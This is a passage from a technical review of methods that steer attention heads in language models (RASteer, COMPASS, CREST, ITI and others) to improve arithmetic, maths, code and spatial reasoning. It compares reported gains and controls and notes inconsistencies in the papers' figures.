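| Subtraction | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 2.50% | 87.91% → 88.00% |
| Multiplication | 17.50% → 17.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 74.08% → 80.08% |
| Division | 19.66% → 23.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

Turning up heads chosen for arithmetic more than doubles Pythia's accuracy on multiplication. This shows that the method can be reused on a new task, but not that turning up the same heads helps across tasks, because new heads were chosen for arithmetic. Rai and colleagues did not test the bracket heads on sums or the arithmetic heads on brackets.

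The gains on arithmetic are also much less consistent than on brackets. GPT-2 XL went from 0% to about 100% on three and four brackets but stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction. If no head promotes the right answer, there is nothing useful to amplify. Llama-3 8B already does well, and its largest gain is six points. RASteer therefore seems to bring out abilities that a model already partly has. The study has no prompt baseline, so a few solved examples in the prompt might work as well.

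### Newer and larger models

The bracket experiments used models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the other models from 2023, so the results may have little bearing on current models, which are far better at code and arithmetic. Studies of newer models support the idea that errors come from competition inside the model, but they also suggest that amplifying the right heads will often not be enough to fix them.

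*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studies calculations in which a single wrong plus or minus sign spoils an otherwise correct answer. In Qwen-2.5-72B, two late layers push towards a minus whatever the right sign is, much as the CodeLlama head always promotes two brackets. A third layer usually counteracts them when the sign should be a plus, and the model makes errors when it doesn't. Most of the push comes from MLPs, and no single attention head accounts for it, so there is no obvious head to turn up or down.

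Agarwal and colleagues steered the models by subtracting a "sign direction" from the residual stream. On integration problems, this corrected 13 of the 14 cases in which Llama-3.3-70B had wrongly written a minus. It corrected almost none in Phi-4, where about 15 layers contribute to the wrong sign and the wrong sign's lead is several times larger than in the other models. Steering also spoiled answers in which a minus was correct, so it largely pushed the models towards plus, like the vector that favoured "contradiction".

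Interference can also come from outside the heads that an experimenter selects. In the memory tests of *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), models had to recognise items they had seen before. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads barely helped, because those heads already attended mostly to the right item. Removing the content of distracting items from the model's activations cut false alarms from 20–30% to about 10%, with almost no loss of correct recognitions. Sharpening attention differs from scaling a head's output, but both leave in place any interference that other heads have written.

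The same heads may promote both correct and wrong answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a puzzle that requires tracking a state through up to 50 actions. They ranked heads by how strongly each one writes the model's chosen answer into the residual stream, separately for correct and wrong answers. Six of the top ten heads were in both lists. Amplifying those six would strengthen whatever answer they had received from earlier layers, including a wrong one. The researchers instead corrected many of the errors by switching off heads that pass wrong information to those six.

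## Steering a few late heads to make a model work out its sums

Amplifying heads does little for arithmetic when no head promotes the right answer. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) instead steers eight heads in a model's last layers so that the model is more likely to begin its response with a word that usually leads to a right answer. A model that would have answered a word problem with just a number then tends to write a few lines of calculation first.

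### A direction from right and wrong answers

Dutta and colleagues prompt the model for a direct answer to each training problem. They mark each reply right or wrong and save every head's output at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. For the two larger training sets, GSM8K and MATH, they keep 800 problems the model got right and 800 it got wrong.

Each head's steering direction points from its average output on the wrongly answered problems, μ₋, to its average on the rightly answered ones, μ₊:

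θ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

They call this the correctness direction. The push is ITI's ασθ, where σ is again the spread of the head's outputs along θ. *Amortized Latent Steering* (2025) had already used the difference between successful and failed solutions on the same kinds of problem, but for a layer's whole hidden state rather than single heads.

ITI gets its directions from head activations recorded while the model reads true and false answers written by someone else. COMPASS records head activations before there is any answer, so its directions can only reflect the question and what the model is about to do with it.

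### Scoring a head by the openings it favours

A head's averages for right and wrong answers nearly always differ, so every head has a correctness direction, but steering most heads along that direction has little effect. To find the heads where it helps, Dutta and colleagues look at the first token of each reply. Right answers often begin with "To" (as in "To find the total…"), while wrong ones often begin with a dollar sign.

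Let Δp(t) be the share of right answers that open with token t minus the share of wrong answers that do. With a steering strength of 1, the push adds this vector to the residual stream:

δ = Oσθ

Multiplying δ by the unembedding matrix gives r(t), the change in the score of each token t. The head's own score is

s = Σ Δp(t) r(t)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Here is an invented example with only three possible openings.

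| Opening | Right answers | Wrong answers | Δp | r | Δp × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 50% | 10% | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.20 |
| Dollar sign | 10% | 40% | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.06 |
| "The" | 40% | 50% | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.01 |

The head scores 0.25. Put another way, pushing it raises the openings of right answers by 0.27 on average and those of wrong answers by 0.02, and the score is the difference. (In practice, Dutta and colleagues combine Δp with the unembedding matrix once, which gives a single vector u, and then take the dot product of u with each head's δ. The result is the same, and the model doesn't have to run again.)

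*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives some independent support for scoring heads this way. Across 24 concepts, steering had more effect when the direction lined up well with the model's output scores.

The score ignores how later layers change the push, so scores for heads in the middle of the model can't be fairly compared with scores for heads near the end. Dutta and colleagues therefore add up the positive scores in each layer. The totals are close to zero for the first two thirds of the model and rise steeply in the last few layers. The researchers try several groups of late layers and several strengths on 300 separate problems, keep the best combination, and steer the eight highest-scoring heads in that group. In the examples they plot, the best group is the last layer (32) for Llama-3.1-8B and the last two layers (35 and 36) for Qwen3-4B.

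### Results on three sets of problems

The table gives accuracy on unseen problems from the datasets used for fitting. GSM8K and SVAMP contain word problems, while MATH-500 contains competition problems. The fourth column gives results for the method in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute* (2025), which shifts every layer along the difference between a step-by-step prompt and a direct one.

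| Model and test | Direct prompt | ITI | Fractional Reasoning | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 79.9% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 68.7% | 81.0% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 44.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
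| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 65.4% | 88.0% |
| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | 74.7% | 64.0% | 85.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma4-12B, MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 72.7% | 79.8% |

COMPASS improves on the direct prompt in all nine rows, by 3 to 39 points. On Qwen3-4B, Fractional Reasoning scores within 1.5 points of COMPASS on every test, so steering a few chosen heads is hardly more accurate on that model than steering every layer.

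Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The average gain on GSM8K is 16 points in the abstract, but the gains in the table average 23. The unsteered baselines are also one to two points lower in the control experiments than in the table. Llama's baseline on MATH-500, for instance, is 42.4% in the table and 40.8% in the controls. The difference in baselines is small compared with the GSM8K gains, but not compared with Llama's gain on MATH-500, which is 2.8 points with one baseline and 4.2 with the other.

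### Random heads, random directions and a single head

Dutta and colleagues ran their main controls on that same combination, Llama on MATH-500.

| Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 40.8% |
| Random heads, correctness direction | 41.1% |
| Chosen heads, random direction | 39.7% |
| Chosen heads, correctness direction | 45.0% |

Neither the chosen heads nor the correctness direction helps without the other. Stöhr and colleagues likewise found no gain from random heads in models that read images. But this benchmark is an odd choice for the test, because COMPASS has its smallest gain here. The full method solves 21 more of the 500 problems than the unsteered model, which could be chance if steering changed whether the answer was correct on more than about 115 of them. The same controls would be more convincing on GSM8K, where the gain is far larger.

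The random heads may also have received a weaker push. A head scores highly partly because its δ is long, so eight high-scoring heads probably move the residual stream further than eight random ones at the same α. When Dutta and colleagues compared groups of layers, they adjusted α to make the total push equal, but they kept α the same in this control.

Llama's GSM8K score rose with the number of heads steered, from 65.0% with none to 75.1% with one, 80.4% with two, 81.9% with four and 83.7% with eight. Steering one head therefore gave about 10 of the 18.7 points gained by steering eight.

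Reversing the direction lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy to 46.8% and Qwen's MATH-500 accuracy from 53.8% unsteered to 28.0%. The sign of the direction therefore matters, but the reversal doesn't show that the direction represents correctness itself, because pushing the model away from "To" might just make it skip its working.

### Why ITI did so badly

ITI lowered accuracy in eight of the nine rows. Like COMPASS, it steers eight heads along the difference between the averages in this comparison. It differs mainly in that it chooses the heads with the most accurate probes. Dutta and colleagues conclude that a head can contain information about correctness without being a useful place to intervene.

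Other experiments also found that accurate detection doesn't guarantee effective steering. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that, in a test on social norms, a probe on one head of a Llama model was right 78.5% of the time, yet steering the selected heads brought no gain. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that the direction that best detected a concept was never the one that best steered it, in any model tested.

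ITI's losses may have been so large simply because the steering was too strong. Dutta and colleagues tried values of α from 8 to 32. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) ran ITI on the same Llama model and MATH-500 problems, but used smaller values and let the model write full solutions. The unsteered model scored 47.8%. With α at 0.5 or 1, ITI scored between 47.2% and 49.8%, depending on the number of heads steered. With α at 5, it scored between 21% and 31%, similar to the 23.6% in the COMPASS paper.

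The two setups are not identical, since Li, Guruprasad and colleagues steered at least 24 heads, which made their total push at a given α larger. Still, a push of eight or more standard deviations is extreme for a head in the middle of a model, because many later layers use its output. A head in the last layer can tolerate such a push because little computation remains to be disrupted. The range of α may therefore have suited COMPASS's late heads much better than ITI's. Gentler steering would probably have avoided the collapse, but on this evidence it would not have produced much of a gain either.

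Heads chosen by detection can still be useful. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues propose a method that picks one to three heads whose outputs best distinguish wrong solutions from right ones. It monitors those heads while the model writes, and when an output moves too far in a direction typical of wrong solutions, it removes that part of the output. The best of six settings tried on the same test raised Llama's MATH-500 score from 47.8% to 53.0%, and the worst raised it to 49.2%. On mathematics, the harm seems to come from pushing strongly at every step, whether the step is right or wrong.

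### Transfer to other mathematics problems

To test transfer, Dutta and colleagues kept the heads, directions and strength unchanged. They used the GSM8K settings on GSM-Plus, which has 9,233 altered versions of GSM8K's test problems, and the MATH settings on HARP, which has 4,780 problems from American mathematics competitions.

| Model and test | Direct prompt | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Plus | 60.4% | 71.1% |
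| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus | 65.6% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARP | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, HARP | 35.4% | 49.1% |

This is near transfer without refitting, and three of the four gains are large. GSM-Plus is a mild test of transfer because its problems are rewritten from the same benchmark. HARP is harder and comes from a different source, so Qwen's 14-point gain there is the best evidence that the intervention works beyond one dataset. Llama gained only 1.2 points on HARP, although its answers grew from 366 tokens to 750.

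All the tests use short-answer mathematics problems. Dutta and colleagues chose new settings for each of the three main datasets and did not try any of these settings on logic puzzles, science questions or code.

### A new ability, or permission to write?

The examples in the paper suggest that steering these heads gets the model to write out its working, rather than making it better at mathematics. When asked how much milk Mary gets from 30 sheep, if half of them give 1 kg and the other half 2 kg, Llama answers "15 kg" without steering. With steering, it begins with "To", works out 15 kg and 30 kg separately, and adds them, which it could surely do already.

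If that is the only effect of steering, it should help about as much as asking the model to work step by step. The next table compares the two methods in eight cases, giving each one's gain in points over the direct prompt.

| Model and test | COMPASS | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | +16.9 | +16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | +2.8 | +4.6 |
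| Llama-3.1-8B, HARP | +1.2 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | +13.6 | +16.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus | +14.8 | +18.5 |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | +38.6 | +46.7 |
| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | +4.6 | +19.6 |

Steering seems to elicit an ability the model already has. It never beats the prompt by as much as one point, and it usually gains a lot where the prompt does. Llama's poor result on HARP fits this explanation, because written working doesn't help Llama much with competition problems.

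The position of the heads supports the same conclusion. When Llama's steered heads are all in the last layer, only that layer's MLP and the unembedding matrix receive the altered stream. Steering can then affect how the model processes later tokens only by changing the words it writes, so any improvement in Llama's arithmetic has to come from that text.

The correctness direction may also partly be a direction for writing out working. Of the direct prompts, only Qwen's forbids working outright. Llama's asks for the answer directly, and its unsteered replies on GSM8K average 93 tokens, far more than a number needs. Models often write more than the answer they were asked for. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for the final answer without any working, and still got replies of more than 16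 tokens to 43% of MATH-500 questions. Those longer replies were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when the researchers forced an immediate answer to the same questions.

So when Dutta and colleagues sort replies into right and wrong, they are probably also separating many of those that show working from those that don't. The difference between the averages would then at least partly reflect whether the model is about to write its working. They could check this by fitting the direction only on replies without working. If steering still helped, the direction would have more to do with correctness than it now appears to.

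*ChainSearch* trained a very small model on a number puzzle in which the model always writes out its whole search, so steering could not help by making it write more. Probes could predict from the model's activations whether it would reach the right answer, but steering its heads along correctness directions gave no consistent gain. In one of the better runs, steering fixed 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 4, and chosen heads did no better than random ones. This is what we would expect if COMPASS works by making the model start the calculation, though a model with 3 million parameters may be weak evidence about one with 8 billion.

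Gemma's result on MATH-500 fits less well, because its accuracy rose by 11 points while its average reply grew only from 347 to 366 tokens. Some replies may have gained a short derivation while others lost a long ramble, but the paper doesn't give the spread of lengths. Steering a model that already has a step-by-step prompt would better test whether steering adds a new ability, but Dutta and colleagues don't report such a test.

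He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, did run that test with a different kind of steering. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, and boosted a single feature at the first token of the reply. Under a direct prompt, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 24.5% to 73.3%. The baseline is lower than the 66.8% in the COMPASS paper because the replies averaged only 17 tokens. With a step-by-step prompt, the same boost added much less, raising Llama's score from 79.3% to 84.1% and Qwen3-4B's from 61.1% to 62.5%.

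The feature came from GSM8K, but it also raised Llama's score on a set of logic puzzles from 50.8% to 61.6%. It didn't help on graduate-level science questions, and neither did step-by-step working. If COMPASS works in a similar way, it might carry over to any task where written working helps. The scores would then show far transfer, although only a tendency to write before answering would have carried over. COMPASS would also help little with models trained to reason at length, which write out their working anyway.

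### The first word, and the saving in tokens

If the steering mostly changes how the reply begins, supplying the first word may be enough. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested this with a vector added to a model's last layer, which they had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first token. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, with no steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the favoured word was "Step", and supplying it worked better than the vector when the model always chose its most likely next token.

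Dutta and colleagues also use the model's most likely next token at every step, and they deliberately selected heads that favour "To". The obvious baseline for COMPASS is therefore to start every reply with "To". This would take almost no compute, but their controls don't include it.

COMPASS gets much of the benefit of step-by-step working with 20% to 70% fewer tokens, which is the practical argument for using it. On SVAMP, Qwen's replies average 68 tokens with steering and 224 with a step-by-step prompt. The loss in accuracy ranges from zero for Llama on GSM8K to 15 points for Gemma on SVAMP.

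Some of the saving may again come from the first word. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) finds that reasoning on GSM8K is shorter when it opens with "To" than when it opens with "Okay", even if the experimenter imposes the opening. Prompts can also shorten the working, without access to the model's heads. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), GPT-4o mini scored 94.6% on GSM8K with ordinary step-by-step working, at 292 tokens per answer, and 92.2% when prompted for bullet points, at 97 tokens. Dutta and colleagues compare COMPASS only with full step-by-step prompts, so it might not shorten answers any more than a prompt that asks for brief working.

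## Steering heads in models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its output, often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they don't need COMPASS to get them to show their working. They are more likely to write too much, for instance by rechecking a sum that was already right or dropping a good approach to try another. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CREST, a method that steers attention heads to try to reduce this.

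### Finding heads that go with second thoughts

CREST splits a model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems into steps at each blank line. A step counts as non-linear if it contains a phrase such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Let me verify", and as linear otherwise. The researchers train a probe on each head's output at the end of a step to predict the step's type. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-1.5B), some of these probes are more than 85% accurate. Probes trained at random tokens do little better than chance.

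The labels are crude, because a "Wait" that catches a real mistake counts the same as one that interrupts a correct solution.

For each selected head, the steering vector v is the head's average output over all non-linear steps. To remove noise, Zhang, Wu and colleagues keep only the part of v that lies along the main directions in which head outputs in that layer vary.

In a first experiment, they subtracted a multiple of v from the 7% of heads with the best probes, at the end of every step. One solution took 17 steps without steering, 12 when they subtracted the vector, and 45 when they added it. All three versions reached the right answer. Across 100 problems, the number of steps changed with the steering strength, but it barely changed when they steered the 7% of heads with the worst probes.

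### Rotating a head's output

The final version of CREST doesn't subtract a constant. It removes whatever part of the head output x lies along v, then stretches the result back to its original length:

x′ = ‖x‖ (x − (x·v)v) / ‖x − (x·v)v‖

Here v has length 1. If v is (0, 1), the toy head's output of (4, 3) first becomes (4, 0) and then (5, 0), which has the same length as (4, 3). Subtracting a constant 2v would turn (4, 3) into (4, 1), but it would also turn (4, 1) into (4, −1), which overshoots. The rotation always stops at zero, so the formula has no steering strength to tune. (The example script in Together AI's *CREST*, the released code, does set a steering coefficient of −4, so the results may depend on a strength after all.)

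The rotation can still be drastic. If v is (0.6, 0.8), it points in almost the same direction as (4, 3), and removing it from (4, 3) leaves only (1.12, −0.84). Stretching this back to the original length of 5 gives (4, −3). Such cases may be common because v is an average of head outputs, whereas ITI uses a difference between two averages. The average includes whatever the head usually outputs at the end of any step, whether or not the step is linear. Zhang, Wu and colleagues don't compare v with a difference vector, which would isolate the second thoughts better.

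To choose the remaining setting, the number of heads to steer, the researchers tried several values on problems from the 2022–24 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Steering 38% of the heads worked best, so they used this share for every model and test. CREST therefore steers far more of a model's heads than ITI or COMPASS does.

### Results on mathematics

The table gives a selection of results. AMC23 is a set of 40 problems from another American competition.

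| Model and test | Accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.0% → 84.8% | −25% |
| R1-1.5B, AMC23 | 72.5% → 90.0% | −38% |
| R1-7B, MATH-500 | 91.6% → 92.4% | −34% |
| R1-7B, AMC23 | 87.5% → 92.5% | −33% |
| R1-7B, AIME 2025 | 43.3% → 43.3% | −33% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 50.0% → 56.7% | −22% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 73.3% → 73.3% | −9% |

The paper's headline figures, 17.5% higher accuracy and 37.6% fewer tokens, both come from R1-1.5B on AMC23. The accuracy gain is 17.5 percentage points, or seven more problems out of 40. Across all 20 combinations of model and test in the paper, accuracy never fell, the median gain is about two points, and the median reduction in tokens is about 20%.

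Some of the smaller numbers are unreliable. For R1-1.5B on AIME 2025, the paper reports a rise from 20% to 30% in one table and from 17.0% to 20.3% in another.

Saving tokens is the more consistent benefit, and part of it can be achieved without steering heads. One of the paper's baselines lowers the scores of words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" as the model writes. On the two smallest models, this saves 6% to 21% of the tokens, compared with 21% to 38% for CREST. Another baseline, Dynasor, stops the model once its answers become consistent. It beats CREST for R1-1.5B on MATH-500, with 89.0% accuracy and about 800 fewer tokens per answer, but does worse on AMC23.

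Shorter reasoning can also raise accuracy by letting more answers finish before they reach the token limit. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing reflection raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.8% to 78.4% in a model the same size as R1-1.5B. But the limit was 4,096 tokens, and R1-1.5B uses about 5,500 on average when the limit is higher, so many of the unsteered answers were probably cut off. Zhang, Wu and colleagues allow 32,768 tokens, so cutoffs should affect the CREST results much less, although they note that a few answers still reach the limit, usually by repeating themselves.

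Adding "use less reflection" to the prompt raised the score in the 4,096-token experiment to 67.2%, well below the score with steering. The CREST paper has no such prompt baseline.

### The same heads on code, science and planning

Zhang, Wu and colleagues calibrated CREST only on MATH, so its MATH-500 scores are in-domain. They say the calibration problems came from MATH-500 itself, but a folder name in the released code suggests that they came from MATH's separate training set. AMC23 and AIME 2025 test near transfer. The earlier AIME problems are a less independent test, because the researchers used them to choose the number of heads.

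They also tested two larger models outside mathematics, using the same heads and vectors for each model as before, without retuning. The tests were LiveCodeBench, which contains programming problems, GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and a planning test in which the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone.

| Test | R1-32B | Tokens | Qwen3-30B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
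| LiveCodeBench | 56.3% → 59.3% | −12% | 66.5% → 73.1% | 0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32.3% → 40.9% | −13% | 70.2% → 70.2% | −6% |
| Calendar planning | 77.1% → 78.7% | −20% | 66.2% → 68.1% | −2% |

Five of the six scores rise and none falls, which is some of the best evidence so far that an unchanged intervention on heads can improve different abilities. The gains probably carry over because the model reconsiders less often, which could help in any long solution, rather than because of anything specific to mathematics.

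However, each gain, taken alone, could be due to chance. The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a set of 167 problems, which would make the gains 5 and 11 problems. The models sample their answers at random, so two unsteered runs would differ by a few problems.

The largest gain, for R1-32B on GPQA-Diamond, is the hardest to trust. The unsteered score of 32.3% is only a little above the 25% expected from guessing, which is strange for a model that solves 62% of AIME problems. Perhaps the grading script couldn't parse many of its answers, and steering made them easier to parse. Steering doesn't change the score of Qwen3-30B, which starts at a more plausible 70.2%.

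It is also unclear whether the choice of heads matters for accuracy. The comparison with low-ranked heads covered only the number of reasoning steps, and it used 7% of the heads rather than 38%. Rotating a random 38% of the heads might shorten the reasoning too.

### Heads assigned to recall, inference and other functions

CREST divides reasoning into two types of step, whereas Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, use eight functions, including retrieval (finding something in the prompt), knowledge recall, calculation and inference. They had GPT-4o break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one function, and people checked the results. They then trained a single classifier to predict the function from the outputs of all the heads together. They ranked the heads by their contribution to the classifier's prediction and kept 59 to 142 per function in Llama-3.1-8B.

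Suppressing a head here means multiplying its output by 0.001, and the effect is measured by how many of the model's answers stay close to the originals. With the retrieval heads suppressed, 8% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to retrieval questions stayed close, compared with 85% when an equal number of random heads were suppressed. The gap was smaller for inference (53% against 70%) and calculation (66% against 83%). In Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing the calculation heads damaged calculation less than suppressing random heads did.

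The heads' functions also overlap. Suppressing Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads left 33% of its answers to recall questions unchanged, compared with 38% when its recall heads were suppressed. By another measure of how similar the answers stayed, suppressing the recall heads had the larger effect.

Ma and colleagues also strengthened heads with ITI's formula, using directions from wrong to right answers on their own dataset. They tested changes to the retrieval heads on 49 new questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage, and changes to the calculation heads on 100 problems from GSM8K. The table gives the number of correct answers.

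| Model and test | No change | Suppressed | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, passages | 28 | 0 | 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, passages | 18 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B, passages | 28 | 7 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B, passages | 25 | 6 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82 | 38 | 84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 64 | 34 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 94 | 34 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 91 | 37 | 92 |

Suppressing the calculation heads reduces the number of problems solved by 30 to 60, but strengthening them adds two at most. Strengthening the heads for understanding word meanings gave practically the same GSM8K scores, so the gains, if real, don't depend on calculation heads in particular. Some of the questions used to find the heads came from GSM8K, so it isn't a new dataset here.

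The passage questions were not used to find the heads, so they test near transfer. Only Qwen3-4B's gain of nine questions looks larger than chance would produce. An answer counts as correct if it contains the passage's exact wording, so strengthening the retrieval heads may have made the model quote more rather than understand more. Neither test has a control that strengthens random heads.

### From an instruction-tuned model to its reasoning sibling

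Neither study tests whether steering that works on an ordinary model also works on a version of it trained to reason. Liu and Sreedhar test this in a 2026 workshop paper, *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, but they add a direction at whole layers rather than to selected heads. They use questions that tempt people into known errors of judgement, such as ignoring how common something is. They get the direction from a probe trained on activations recorded before the model begins to answer.

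In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing the steering strength from +5 to −5 steadily raised the share of answers that fell for the trap from 31% to 69%. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but more training on long reasoning, the same procedure changed the share by at most five points, with no clear trend. The experiments covered four layers, including the one where the probe worked best.

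The push may have been too weak for the reasoning model. Liu and Sreedhar used the same range of strengths for both models without adjusting for the size of each model's activations, and in a follow-up test the push barely changed the reasoning model's predictions. They say a calibrated or changing push might work. Another possible explanation is that the reasoning model has thousands of tokens in which to revise a tentative answer, whereas the ordinary model answers soon after the push begins.

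Fixed vectors can control some behaviour in reasoning models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding or subtracting such vectors raises or lowers how often these models backtrack or express uncertainty on 50 unseen tasks. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a vector computed from a base model's activations made the version finetuned for reasoning backtrack, about as well as a vector computed from the finetuned model's own activations. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, even though the direction was present in its activations.

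Transfer seems easier between models that already behave alike. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection*, vectors for suppressing reflection raised the score of another reasoning model of the same size and architecture by 15 points without being recomputed. Sinii and colleagues also found that their trained vectors work on other models in the same family. These vectors all act on layers, not individual heads, so it remains unclear whether a particular set of heads would carry over to another model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues choose new heads for every model.

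### A fixed direction in a changing solution

A long solution may go well for twenty steps and then go wrong in one. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues argue that a fixed correction disturbs the steps that were right and may still miss the one that was wrong. They name CREST as an example of a fixed correction but don't test it.

The objection applies more fully to ITI's constant push than to CREST, which acts only at the end of a step and changes a head's output more when that output lies closer to v. The released code can also skip steps where a probe gives a low score. But CREST still can't detect whether a second thought is needed. If a model has just written "7 + 5 = 13", "Wait" would be a good next word, but CREST makes it less likely. Accuracy never fell in the paper's tests, so either this happens rarely or the benefits of shorter reasoning make up for it.

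To fit their own method, which corrects a head only when its output looks like one from a wrong solution, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues sample several solutions to each training problem and compare the head's average output on right and wrong ones. The matrix B holds the main directions of these differences, and μ is the head's average output on right solutions. At each token, the method calculates

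d = ‖B(z − μ)‖²

and leaves the head output z alone unless d is above a threshold, which they set so that most tokens in right solutions fall below it. Above the threshold, the output becomes

z′ = z − αBᵀB(z − μ)

Suppose B picks out the toy head's second number, μ is (3, 1), α is 1 and the threshold is 3. An output of (4, 2) has d = 1, so the method leaves it unchanged. An output of (4, 3) has d = 4, which is above the threshold, so the method changes it to (4, 1).

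Li, Guruprasad and colleagues report results for code and for a second model, in addition to the gain on MATH-500 with Llama described earlier. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of programming problems.

| Model and test | No steering | ITI | Adaptive correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, MATH-500 | 61.4% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, GSM8K | 89.9% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, HumanEval | 56.0% | 46.3% | 60.4% |
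| Gemma-4-E4B, MBPP | 58.7% | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 56.1% | 57.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 56.2% | 54.8% | 57.4% |

On mathematics, Gemma does as well with a fixed push as with the adaptive method. The adaptive method beats ITI on code, mainly because ITI lowers three of the four scores there. Compared with no steering, the adaptive method raises code scores by one to four points, well within the margins of error.

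The directions for code came from a third set of programming problems, so HumanEval and MBPP both test near transfer. The researchers refitted the method for mathematics and did not try those settings on code. CREST's test across subjects is therefore more demanding, even though its direction is fixed.

Llama and Gemma also wrote ordinary solutions in these tests rather than the very long ones that CREST is designed for. The only reasoning model in the study, GPT-OSS-20B, had to generate molecules written as text. The adaptive method raised the share of valid molecules from 50.4% to 54.8%. ITI raised it to 57.8%, but its molecules were predicted to bind less well to the target protein. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) adapts its steering to the state of the reasoning, but it steers the model's hidden states rather than selected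 heads.

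## Amplifying heads in models that read images

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into image tokens, and a language model processes these together with the words of the question. The language model has ordinary attention heads, so experimenters can steer them in the same ways as those in a text-only model.

Models that read images are often bad at judging where things are. Given a photo of two objects, Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, correctly tells left from right 70.5% of the time and above from below 61.3%. Guessing would give 50%. Stöhr and colleagues tried to improve these judgements in Gemma and two other small models, Ministral3-3B and InternVL3.5-4B, by amplifying one to twelve heads.

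### Swapping two objects

Each pair of images shows the same two objects in opposite positions. Some images show plain red and blue shapes, some show computer-generated 3D objects, and some are photos from the existing WhatsUp dataset. The model gets the same question about both images in a pair, such as "Is the dog above or below the table?", and has to answer in one word.

Stöhr and colleagues find the relevant heads by activation patching between the two images of a pair. A head's recovery score is 1 if patching in its output from one image fully restores the model's answer for that image, and 0 if patching changes nothing. They use only pairs where the model answers correctly for both images. Each answer is correct equally often, so always favouring "left" does not raise a head's score.

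Single heads in the image encoder have little effect, with recovery scores of at most 0.05 apart from one noisy case. But copying the encoder's whole output restores 98% to 100% of the answer, so the information is spread over many heads. In the language model, a few heads stand out. The best of Gemma's 272 heads has a recovery score of 1.0, compared with 0.32 for the best of Ministral's 832 and 0.26 for the best of InternVL's 1,152. Six of Ministral's ten strongest heads are the same for all three spatial pairs (left/right, above/below and front/behind).

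### Necessary but not sufficient

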